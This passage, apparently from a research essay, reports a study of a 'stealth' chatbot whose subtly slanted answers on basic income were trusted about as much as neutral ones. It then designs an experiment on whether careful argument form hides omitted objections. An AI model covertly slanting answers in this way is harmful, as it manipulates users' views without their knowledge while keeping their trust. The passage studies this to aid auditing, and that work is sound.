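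Users of the stealth chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated the ordinary version, by 0.12 standard deviations, but trusted it about as much. Velez and colleagues also report an unintended difference in the form of the arguments. Those against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits, while those in favour often mentioned no trade-offs. The arguments in favour had more effect (0.057 standard deviations, compared with 0.022), but they also appeared more often and reached people with different starting views, so the gap can't be attributed to form.

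A direct test could use four rent-control answers of equal length that all recommend a cap. Two would give complete reasons and reply to an objection, and two would assert the same points without support. Within each pair, one answer would raise a strong objection, that caps discourage building, and the other would raise only a weak one about paperwork. Readers would rate how one-sided their answer was and how much they trusted it, and write down the best case against a cap. Opponents of rent control would then grade what they wrote.

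The important quantity is whether careful form makes the missing objection harder to notice:

$$(\bar r_{\text{weak}} - \bar r_{\text{strong}})_{\text{careful}} - (\bar r_{\text{weak}} - \bar r_{\text{strong}})_{\text{bare}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average rating of one-sidedness. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d = 0.2$ standard deviations, each answer would need

$$n = \frac{4(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{4 \times 7.84}{0.04} = 784$$

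readers, or 3,136 in total, which is fewer than took part in DeliberationBench. If the result were negative, careful form would be helping to hide the slant, and auditors would have reason to check high-scoring answers for omissions especially closely.
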